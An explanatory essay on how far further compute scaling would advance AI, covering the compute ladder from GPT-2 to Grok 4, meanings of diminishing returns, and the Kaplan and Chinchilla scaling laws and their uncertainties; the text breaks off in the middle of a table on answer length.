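# How much further compute scaling would matter for AI progress, and how to judge diminishing returns

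## What it means to multiply compute, and what "diminishing returns" can mean

Compute is the AI industry's word for the arithmetic that computer chips carry out to build and run AI models. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Training nudges those numbers again and again until the network predicts text well, and every nudge costs arithmetic. The unit of account is the FLOP: one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second looks confusingly similar but measures how fast a chip works, not how much work it has done.)

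Since about 2019, developers have improved their models in large part by using more computation (FLOP). Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's error to the compute used to train it, and the fits have been smooth enough for companies to base plans on them. Forecasters still disagree about whether another 100x or 1,000x increase in compute would be a modest step along a flattening curve or an enormous change. Part of that disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use "compute" for several quantities and "diminishing returns" for several patterns.

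Increases in compute are so large that people usually count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A 100x increase is two OOMs, 1,000x is three, and 1,000,000x is six. A millionfold increase is therefore twice as large as a thousandfold one when measured in OOMs, but it takes a thousand times as much arithmetic. Many arguments about scaling depend on which of these two measures a person has in mind.

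### The ladder from GPT-2 to Grok 4

*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the standard starting figures for three OpenAI models. The last row below, for an xAI model, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The notation 4e21 means a 4 followed by 21 zeros.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above |
|---|---|---|
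| GPT-2 (2019) | 4e21 | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 75x |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 67x |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 25x |

GPT-4 took about 5,000 times the compute of GPT-2, and Grok 4 took about 125,000 times, or about five orders of magnitude. Scaling up from Grok 4 by 100x would mean a training run of 5e28 FLOP, 1,000x would mean 5e29, and 1,000,000x would mean 5e32. On Ord's figures, 100x is slightly more than one step between GPT generations (Epoch AI rounds the historical step to 100x). A 1,000,000x increase is a little over three of these steps, which is more than the entire increase from GPT-2 to Grok 4.

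The largest estimate, 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, is uncertain. Grok 4 was already at the top of Epoch AI's estimates in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would pass 1e27 FLOP by June 2027. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026, though developers mostly keep these numbers private. Epoch AI used xAI's often vague public statements to estimate that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost about $490 million. Dividing 5e26 FLOP by those hours gives about 560 trillion operations per chip per second. Other estimates are even less certain. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP and labels the figure "speculative".

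The true frontier may well have moved past Grok 4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the largest site's capacity at over twenty GPT-4s a month, or more than 4e26 FLOP. Training a single model on the whole site for three months would therefore take more than 1e27 FLOP. It is not publicly known whether any company has used a site that way.

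### Which compute?

All the figures in the ladder are training compute, the total used to produce one model. It has two parts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training software rewards successful attempts.

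Developers also spend compute on experiments and inference. Experiments are mostly trial runs that never reach the public; together with training, they make up a developer's R&D compute. Inference is the running of a finished model, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of AI progress that treats these uses of compute as separate inputs. In the model, training compute raises a system's capabilities directly, while experimental compute and the inference compute used for research help produce better algorithms.

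Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The 10% share is rough because the estimate relies on press reports of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference.

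"100x more compute" is ambiguous unless we specify which compute. Suppose a developer increases its R&D compute 100x. If it still puts a tenth of that compute into its largest training run, the run is also 100x larger. If the share rises from a tenth to half, the run is 500x larger. If the share falls to a fiftieth, the run is only 20x larger, and most of the new chips go to experiments, which affect the model through better methods. Inference compute is ambiguous too. A 100x increase could mean serving 100x as many users, which doesn't change the model's ability, or doing 100x as much reasoning on each question, which may improve it.

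A company's total compute can grow while the training compute of its newest model falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier, and Epoch AI treats it as the exception to the 100x-per-generation pattern. It is therefore a mistake to judge the returns to scaling by treating GPT-5 as the product of seventeen times more compute.

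### Loss, and effective compute

Judging the returns to compute requires a measure of what the compute improves. For pre-training, the usual measure is loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that no model can remove is called irreducible, and the rest is reducible.

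Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should publish this number so that outsiders can compare their progress, and released OpenAI's own figures on a fixed set of text kept out of training. (Perplexity is the same quantity before taking the logarithm.) GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. These differences look small, and how much they matter in practice is a separate question from how much compute they took. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that loss covers only pre-training and that scores from different model families don't compare cleanly, since each developer has its own data and its own way of splitting text into tokens. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scores close to GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, although later stages of training made GPT-5.2 far more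 capable.

Effective compute is an attempt to measure better algorithms and more computation on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If this year's algorithms reach a given level of performance with a third of the compute that last year's needed, each FLOP today counts as three FLOP from a year ago. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts typical growth in physical training compute at about 4.5x a year and the contribution from algorithms at roughly another 3x, which together make over 10x a year.

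The apparent return depends on whether we count physical or effective compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, physical compute grew about 5,000x, or 3.7 OOMs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew 100,000x to 1,000,000x, or five to six OOMs. The same improvement therefore looks smaller per tenfold increase when measured against effective compute. A forecast of "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump from 5,000x more compute" implicitly assumes that algorithms will keep improving too. Using a single multiplier for algorithmic progress is also a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms improved by 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, so how much more each FLOP achieves may depend on how many are used.

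### Four things people call diminishing returns

In the loosest sense, "diminishing returns" means that each extra FLOP improves a model less than the one before. An extra 1e25 FLOP improves a model already trained with 1e26 FLOP less than it improves one trained with 1e24. Nearly everyone accepts this about AI training, and it is true of most things people spend resources on.

It is a much stronger claim that the gain from each tenfold increase is falling. This claim compares the gain from going from 1e25 to 1e26 with the gain from going from 1e26 to 1e27. If both steps bring the same improvement, returns are log-linear, even though the second step takes ten times as much compute as the first. If the second step brings less, returns are diminishing even on a logarithmic scale of compute, which is the scale that makes them look best.

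Some people use "diminishing returns" to mean a ceiling. A model can't answer more than 100% of a test's questions, and its loss can't fall below the irreducible part. Near a ceiling, gains shrink however much compute is added. But models can reach the top score on a test while the ability it tests keeps improving, so a ceiling on a measure is only weak evidence that the underlying ability has stopped growing.

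Lastly, people often mean a falling gain per dollar or per year, which depends on factors outside the model. Even if the gain per FLOP stays the same, the gain per dollar rises when chips become cheaper, and the gain per year falls when investors lose patience and compute grows more slowly.

The yearly measure is easily mistaken for the others. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 on, some seven times faster. The chart plots loss against release date, so more compute, better algorithms or better data could each have steepened the line. It therefore doesn't show that returns to compute have stopped diminishing. Part of the acceleration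 may also be a measurement artifact, as Ord suspects. Mowshowitz, who reports the suspicion, doubts it but notes that the set of test text is small.

### Three curves, with invented numbers

Most claims about scaling assume that results follow one of three curves as compute grows. In a power law, the result is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the result by the same factor. The power is negative if the result shrinks with compute, as error does, and positive if it grows. In a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the result. An S-curve rises slowly at first, then steepens, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

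The table applies the three multiples to each. C is compute as a multiple of today's largest run, so today C = 1. All the numbers are made up and kept round for convenience, and they don't come from the exponents that researchers have fitted.

| Invented curve | Today | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, shrinking: error = C^(−0.1) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Power law, growing: task length = C^(1/3) hours | 1 | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
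| Logarithm: score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C) | 50 | 70 | 80 | 110 |
| S-curve: odds of passing a test triple with each tenfold | 10% | 50% | 75% | 98.8% |

In every row, the gain per extra FLOP falls from start to finish. This is reason enough to be wary of arguments that stop at "there are diminishing returns", since the phrase is true of both a system that goes from one-hour tasks to hundred-hour tasks and one that stalls just under 100%.

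The rows differ in how much each tenfold increase in compute adds. The logarithm gains 10 points every time. The shrinking error falls by the same proportion each time, about a fifth of what is left, so the absolute reduction drops from 0.21 at the first step to 0.16 at the second and 0.07 at the sixth. The gain in task length grows, from a little over one hour at the first tenfold to more than fifty hours at the sixth.

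Irreducible error makes the gains from more compute look smaller to a reader who sees only the total error. Suppose there is 1.00 of irreducible error in addition to the 1.00 in the table. A millionfold increase in compute still removes three quarters of the reducible error, but the total falls only from 2.00 to 1.25, a drop of less than 40%.

The S-curve is the easiest to misread, because returns can look accelerating, steady or collapsing depending on which stretch of it someone sees. With successive tenfold increases in compute, its values are 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 96.4 and 98.8%. The gain per tenfold increase grows at first, from 15 points to 25. The values 25, 50 and 75% lie on a straight line, and someone who had only those would predict 100% at the next tenfold increase, where the curve gives 90%. By the last increase, the gain has shrunk to 2.4 points.

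### How to read a logarithmic axis

Charts of AI progress usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100, or from 100,000 to 1,000,000. On such a chart, the invented score of 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C) is a straight line that rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

Each 10-point gain along the straight line takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. If a unit is the compute used in today's largest run, the first 10 points take 9 extra units, the next 10 take 90, and the 10 after that take 900. The gain per unit falls from 1.1 points to 0.11 to 0.011. The slope of the score against compute is 10/(C × ln 10), or about 4.3/C, so it falls to a tenth when compute grows tenfold. On an ordinary axis running up to 1,000,000x, the gain from the first 100x would fit in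 the first ten-thousandth of the chart's width, and the rest would look close to flat. Both charts are correct, but the logarithmic one shows the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute, while the ordinary one shows the gain from adding one more chip.

Ord bases his case for pessimism on this relationship. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart showing that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Forethought's essay points out that steady gains in accuracy therefore need exponentially growing compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a method is using brute force and isn't really solving the problem. The arithmetic is right, but whether it is worrying depends on how many more tenfold increases in compute developers can afford and how useful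 each one would be. Ord grants that the early believers in scaling were impressed because spending still had so much room to grow.

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a straight line means a power law, and its slope is the exponent. The slope is hard to judge by eye because plotting software stretches the axes to fill the frame. Ord's example is a well-known set of OpenAI charts from 2020, in which the loss appears to fall steeply from one corner to the other, but the numbers on the axes show it halving over a millionfold increase in compute.

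When training compute grows by a constant factor each year, plotting scores against time is equivalent to plotting them against the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or tenfold every 1.4 years. At that rate, the invented score rises about 7 points a year, and progress looks steady over time. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years and the score would rise only 3 points a year. Commentators would report that scaling had hit diminishing returns, even though each tenfold increase in compute would still raise the score by the same amount.

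### Elasticity

A standard way for economists to state returns without a graph is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs are held fixed. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, it is the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic, and for a power law it is the exponent. The invented task length has an elasticity of one third, so 1% more compute gives tasks about 0.33% longer. For large multiples, you raise the multiple of compute to the power of the elasticity, so 100x the compute gives 4.6x the length, not 33x. An elasticity below one means that output grows less than in proportion to compute, which is how economists would usually state diminishing returns to a single input.

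Only a power law has a constant elasticity. In the invented example, the S-curve's elasticity falls from 0.43 to below 0.01. The logarithmic score's elasticity falls from 0.087 to 0.039 over the millionfold increase, even though every tenfold adds the same 10 points, because 10 points are a smaller fraction of 100 than of 50. Relabelling the scale to start at 500 instead of 50 would also change the elasticity. Elasticity is therefore meaningful for quantities with a true zero, such as hours or dollars, but has rather little meaning for an index whose zero point is a convention.

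It is hard to isolate the effect of compute, with other inputs held fixed, from historical data. No one has repeated GPT-2's training with the same algorithms and text but 5,000 times the compute. GPT-4 also had more data and several years of better methods, so drawing a curve through the two models as a function of FLOP means attributing all of the improvement to compute.

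## What the pre-training scaling laws predict for the next 100x, 1,000x and 1,000,000x

Scaling-law studies are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on compute. Researchers train many small models with one recipe on one kind of text, varying model size and training length, and fit a formula to the resulting losses. They use the formula to predict the loss at compute budgets nobody has tried. Two of these formulas dominate the argument about diminishing returns. The 2020 formula implies that halving the loss takes a million times more compute. People often cite the 2022 formula as implying that each halving takes 90 times more. Both figures follow from their formulas, but they refer to different losses.

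### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). When they divided each compute budget well between a larger model and more training, the total loss L fell as a power of compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, with C₀ ≈ 2.7e28 FLOP

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A 100x increase therefore cuts the loss by 21%, a 1,000x increase by 29%, and a 1,000,000x increase by about half. The exponent of 0.050 includes a correction for how much text the models processed between updates. Without that correction, the exponent is 0.057, and a 1,000,000x increase would cut the loss by 55%.

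This law leaves out irreducible loss, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated where the law would fail. Their recipe put most new compute into larger models and increased the training text only as about the 0.26 power of compute. Another of their fits showed how slowly loss falls when data is the bottleneck. Together, the two fits imply that limited data would eventually slow the improvement to roughly the 0.03 power of compute, which contradicts the law's 0.050. The two predictions cross at around 9e23 FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, though Kaplan and colleagues thought the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-4 used over 20 times the compute at that crossing point and Grok 4 nearly 600 times, so by this estimate the law had probably stopped holding before today's largest runs.

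### The 2022 law and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They also trained a much larger model called Chinchilla to test their conclusions, and the law has taken its name. It gives the loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

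L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the shortfall from having a model of limited size, and the third is the shortfall from training it on a limited amount of text. The unit is the nat, which just means that the loss uses natural logarithms.

To get a prediction in terms of compute, we need the best N and D for each budget. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and a larger model leaves fewer tokens for the same money. The loss is lowest where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two shortfalls then stay in a fixed ratio and shrink together as compute grows. Substituting D = C/6N gives a reducible loss proportional to C^(−γ), where

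γ = αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154

Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same multiple for halving a model's error, since its error rate on a short answer is roughly proportional to its reducible loss when both are small.

The exponent gives only the proportion of the reducible loss that remains. To convert that proportion to nats, we also need the formula's coefficient. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) condenses the formula to L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155). The table below applies the laws to the three multiples, starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP as if all of it had gone into pre-training with the best mix of model size and data. It also includes a re-fit of the Chinchilla data from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues,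 2024), which has a higher floor of 1.82 and a compute exponent of 0.178.

| Prediction | 5e26 FLOP | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss left, Kaplan and colleagues | 100% | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| Reducible loss left, Hoffmann and colleagues | 100% | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| Reducible loss left, Besiroglu and colleagues | 100% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| Total loss in nats, Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
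| Total loss in nats, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.82 |

The values in nats are specific to Chinchilla's text and the way it was split into tokens, so OpenAI's published losses, which are all below 1, don't contradict a floor of 1.69.

Under the published Chinchilla law, 100x more compute than Grok 4's would halve the reducible loss but lower the total loss by only 2%. A well-balanced model would have a reducible loss of 0.48 nats with GPT-2's compute, 0.25 with GPT-3's, 0.13 with GPT-4's and 0.08 with Grok 4's. Another 100x would lower it to 0.04. That is about the same proportional reduction as each of the GPT steps, but in nats it is a third of the reduction from GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's, because there is so little left to remove.

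Even a small gain of 0.04 nats per token adds up over a text. Over 1,000 tokens, the better model would assign the true text e^40 times the probability that the other model does. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula for how many tokens an ideal observer needs to see, on average, to tell with 95% reliability which of two models predicts text better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, so for 0.04 nats it is fewer than 70 tokens, or a few sentences. The difference is therefore real, but these calculations don't measure its practical value.

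### Why one law needs a million and the other ninety

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the floor. If the Chinchilla formula is exactly right, fitting a power law with no floor to part of the curve gives the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the total loss. Around 1e20 FLOP, within the range Kaplan and colleagues explored, the formula gives a total loss of 2.54 nats, of which 0.85 is reducible. The fitted exponent would then be 0.155 × 0.85/2.54, or 0.052, almost exactly the 2020 value. At Grok 4's budget the reducible share is about 4%, and the same mistake would give an exponent of 0.007. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report from their own experiments that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

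The floor explains only part of the difference. In the 2020 data, the loss fell from about 6 to about 3 over a millionfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that the floor for their text might be about 1.7. With that subtracted, the reducible loss fell from 4.3 to 1.3, a cut of 70% rather than 50%. That implies an exponent of about 0.087, or a halving for every 3,000x increase in compute. On this rough reading of a chart, subtracting the floor accounts for about two and a half of the four orders of magnitude between a million and ninety.

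Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the rest of the gap largely to how the 2020 study counted parameters. It left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can use. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one, and many of the 2020 models were tiny. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law on models of those sizes, counted parameters in the 2020 way and dropped the floor, they roughly recovered the 2020 exponent. The two studies therefore seem to have measured much the same curve, and it would be a mistake to treat 0.05 and 0.154 as pessimistic and optimistic estimates of one quantity.

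### Ord's twentieth power

Toby Ord's Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox* uses the 2020 exponent. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results are, if anything, worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so the compute required grows faster than any fixed power.

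Both this and the million figure are correct for total loss. But a constant floor alone can produce this kind of bend. With a floor of 1.69, Ord's accuracy measure cannot exceed 1/1.69, or 0.59, and a model with Grok 4's compute would already be at 0.565. No amount of compute could double that, even if the model learned to predict everything in text that can be predicted.

Total loss is the wrong denominator for judging improvement, as a thought experiment from Kaplan and colleagues helps to show. If a string of random tokens were added to every text in the training set, every model's loss would rise by the same constant, because nothing can predict random tokens. Halving the total would then take far more compute or become impossible, yet the models would be exactly as good at real text as before. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the distance from the noise floor would be the more meaningful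 measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance might represent a large improvement in quality.

If we measure accuracy as one divided by the reducible loss, the compute required grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy on the published Chinchilla fit and as the 5.6th power on the re-fit. Ord's broader point about steeply rising compute requirements still holds, since each halving of the reducible loss takes about 90x more compute on the published fit. But his twentieth-power figure and his claim that Chinchilla makes things worse depend on including the irreducible loss, which no model could remove. Ord could fairly reply that no one has observed the irreducible loss. It is estimated from the fit, and an overestimate would make the returns look better than they are.

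### What Chinchilla changed about spending compute

The two laws also imply different ways to use a larger budget. For 10x more compute, the 2020 study recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 3.2 times more of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. By the fitted formula, the better balance cut the reducible loss by about 17%, as much as a threefold increase in compute would have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates this gain for any budget and finds that it grows approximately as a power of compute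 above roughly 1e23 FLOP. Returns under the 2020 recipe would therefore have been worse than those in the table.

The table also assumes that there will be enough new text to train on. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 5e26 FLOP has 2 trillion parameters and trains on 41 trillion tokens. Both numbers grow tenfold with 100x the compute and a thousandfold with 1,000,000x, reaching 2 quadrillion parameters and 41 quadrillion tokens. The law describes models trained on each piece of text no more than once, so a shortage of new text would make the returns worse than the law predicts.

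### How far the predictions reach beyond the data

The most tightly controlled part of the Chinchilla study used compute budgets from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, a range of less than three orders of magnitude. Grok 4's training compute is already five orders of magnitude above the top of that range. Another 100x would widen the gap to seven, and 1,000,000x would widen it to eleven. Predicting the effect of a millionfold increase therefore means extrapolating over four times as many orders of magnitude as the study measured.

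Hoffmann and colleagues warned about "significant uncertainty extrapolating out many orders of magnitude". For a model with 10 trillion parameters, for example, their three methods give optimal training sets of 216 trillion, 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion tokens. They also found that the best loss at each compute budget doesn't follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, so projections from their smallest models differ from projections from their largest. They left the study of this curvature to later work.

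The choice of formula matters more the further one extrapolates. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the Chinchilla terms for size and data but raises their sum to another fitted power. At the compute budgets of frontier models, its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a different formula and reports that it extrapolates much better than Chinchilla's. Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the two-variable formula because it often fits worse than the alternatives and has little theory behind it. But in their experiments, which mostly used very small models, power laws with a floor fit better than exponential decay, with squared errors usually at least five times smaller and often 50 to 100 times smaller.

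Theory doesn't settle the compute exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues note that, in simplified settings, the two reducible terms in the loss could fall as fast as the inverse square root of model size and of data. At that rate, the compute exponent would be 0.25, and every 16x increase in compute would halve the reducible loss. The measured exponents are lower, and nobody has convincingly explained why they have the values they do or whether better methods could raise them.

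### Errors in the exponent and in the floor

Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't get the original Chinchilla data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points poorly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper itself recommended and used about 20, and its error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors traced the problem to a setting that made the fitting software stop too early. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit agrees with the ratio of about 20, which is a good reason to prefer it to the published formula.

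The difference between the published compute exponent, 0.154, and the re-fitted one, 0.178, hardly matters at 100x, where the laws predict that 49% and 44% of the reducible loss will remain. At 1,000,000x they predict 11.9% and 8.5%, so one prediction is 1.4 times the other. The gap is larger in terms of compute. Under the re-fitted law, about 155,000x is enough to match what the published law predicts for 1,000,000x. An error of 0.01 in the exponent shifts the predicted remainder by about 5% over two orders of magnitude of compute and by about 15% over six.

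Larger errors are possible. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this barely affected the results. When they deliberately shifted every model's count by up to 40 million parameters in either direction, the size exponent α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90. If the data exponent stays at its re-fitted value, the compute exponent ranges from 0.13 to 0.21, and halving the reducible loss takes between 28x and about 215x as much compute. The smallest Chinchilla models had only about 42 million parameters, so this stress test does not show the plausible range. But studies have differed on whether to count embedding parameters, which can introduce roughly this type of error.

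For predictions of total loss, the floor is the less reliable part of the fit. The two Chinchilla fits have floors of 1.69 and 1.82, a difference of 0.12 nats. That difference is larger than the reducible loss remaining at Grok 4's compute budget, which is 0.08 nats on the published fit and 0.05 on the re-fit. The standard error of the re-fit's floor is 0.03 nats, which is also larger than the 0.026-nat reduction in loss that the re-fit predicts from the next 100x of compute. The floor is this uncertain because it lies below any loss the researchers observed. Their chart of losses runs from 2 to 5, and the floor is inferred from how the curve bends over that range.

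This makes the percentages in the table less informative than they look. "Half of the reducible loss" is a stable prediction as a proportion, but nobody knows how large the reducible loss is. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists a related limitation: at large enough budgets, the predicted loss is almost entirely the irreducible floor, every sensible way of training gives nearly the same loss, and extrapolating the formula stops being useful.

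### Tests on larger models

The best public test at large scale is still GPT-4. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. The extrapolation covered at least four orders of magnitude, while the next 100x covers two. This is good evidence for the form of the law, although OpenAI ran and reported the test itself. The paper also lists two power laws from other work that have no floor and have exponents near 0.048, so the 2020 value is easy to reproduce if one leaves out the floor.

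*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares power laws with and without a floor on Pythia, a public family of models. It fits each form to a small set of pilot runs and then predicts the losses of larger models. The law without a floor underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats, even though that model is much smaller than Chinchilla or Gopher. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% on one version of the training data, and from 22% to 10% on another.

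The paper also fits curves to the smaller Chinchilla runs and uses them to predict the loss of the 24 largest. A power law was off by 1.3% on average, and a more flexible curve by 0.8%. These are excellent predictions by the usual standards, but 1.3% of a loss between 2 and 3 is about 0.03 nats, and the published Chinchilla law predicts a drop of only 0.04 nats from the next 100x of compute. So at the frontier, a formula can predict the total loss almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much improvement is left.

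There doesn't seem to be a public test from 2025 or 2026 on a run of Grok 4's size. OpenAI has published losses but not the compute used to reach them, so they can't serve as such a test.

### What the law implies for developers on a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues argue from the Chinchilla scaling law that the biggest spenders will eventually lose most of their advantage. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on every model. Both start with 1e20 FLOP. Each year, better chips provide 1.4x as much computation per dollar and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8x as effective, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9x a year. The frontier developer gets the same improvements and also increases its spending 3.6x a year, so its effective compute grows 14x a year.

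The frontier model pulls ahead at first, but the gap later narrows because both models' reducible losses are shrinking towards zero. With an exponent of 0.155, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 nats after a little over three years. After ten years, the frontier developer spends roughly 340,000 times as much per model, and the gap has shrunk to 0.09 nats. With an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years by the authors' estimate. Convergence in their model therefore doesn't depend on the exact exponent, though its timing does.

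But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. After ten years, the meek model has about seven times as much reducible loss as the frontier model, and this ratio keeps growing as long as the difference in spending does. An ideal observer would still need only about 30 tokens to tell which model was better. The argument works if the difference in nats is what matters, but it fails if each halving of the reducible loss is worth as much as the last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept in a later paper with Fogelson and colleagues that whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured.

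Their evidence from released models is mixed. At a fixed price per token, cheap models have caught up with the best ones on a knowledge test, but a comparison by parameter count was inconclusive. They limit the loss argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to models that learn from data they generate themselves.

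## How extra compute shows up in test scores, capability indices and task length

Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, but people need a whole answer to be right or a whole job to be finished. The same fall in loss can greatly raise one test score and leave another unchanged.

### From loss to a test score

Suppose a question has one correct answer, T tokens long, and the model has to get every token right. If we set the irreducible loss aside, a reducible loss of L means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−L). If its chances on successive tokens are independent, the chance of getting all T of them right is

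accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

Fogelson and colleagues use this formula to explain why test scores tend to follow an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. LT is the loss summed over the whole answer. When LT is large, halving it barely raises the score. At LT = 20 the model is right about twice in a billion attempts, and at LT = 10 about once in 22,000. When LT is small, accuracy is already close to 100%, so the score changes visibly only between these extremes.

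An answer with LT = 2 has 14% accuracy. Under the published Chinchilla law, 100x more compute cuts the reducible loss to 49% of its former value, which lowers LT to 0.98 and raises accuracy to 37%. Accuracy reaches 50% with 1,000x more compute (LT = 0.69) and 79% with 1,000,000x (LT = 0.24). The six successive tenfold increases add 11.1, 12.8, 12.8, 11.5, 9.6 and 7.6 percentage points. The curve is steepest at LT = 1, where accuracy is 37%, and even there a tenfold increase adds only about 13 points. Raising accuracy on such a question from 10% to 90% would take nearly nine orders of magnitude more compute.

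Longer answers are further down the curve. With Grok 4's estimated reducible loss of 0.08 nats, LT = 2 corresponds to a 25-token answer. The table also includes a shorter and a longer answer.

| Length of answer | Today | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 67% | 82% | 87% | 95% |
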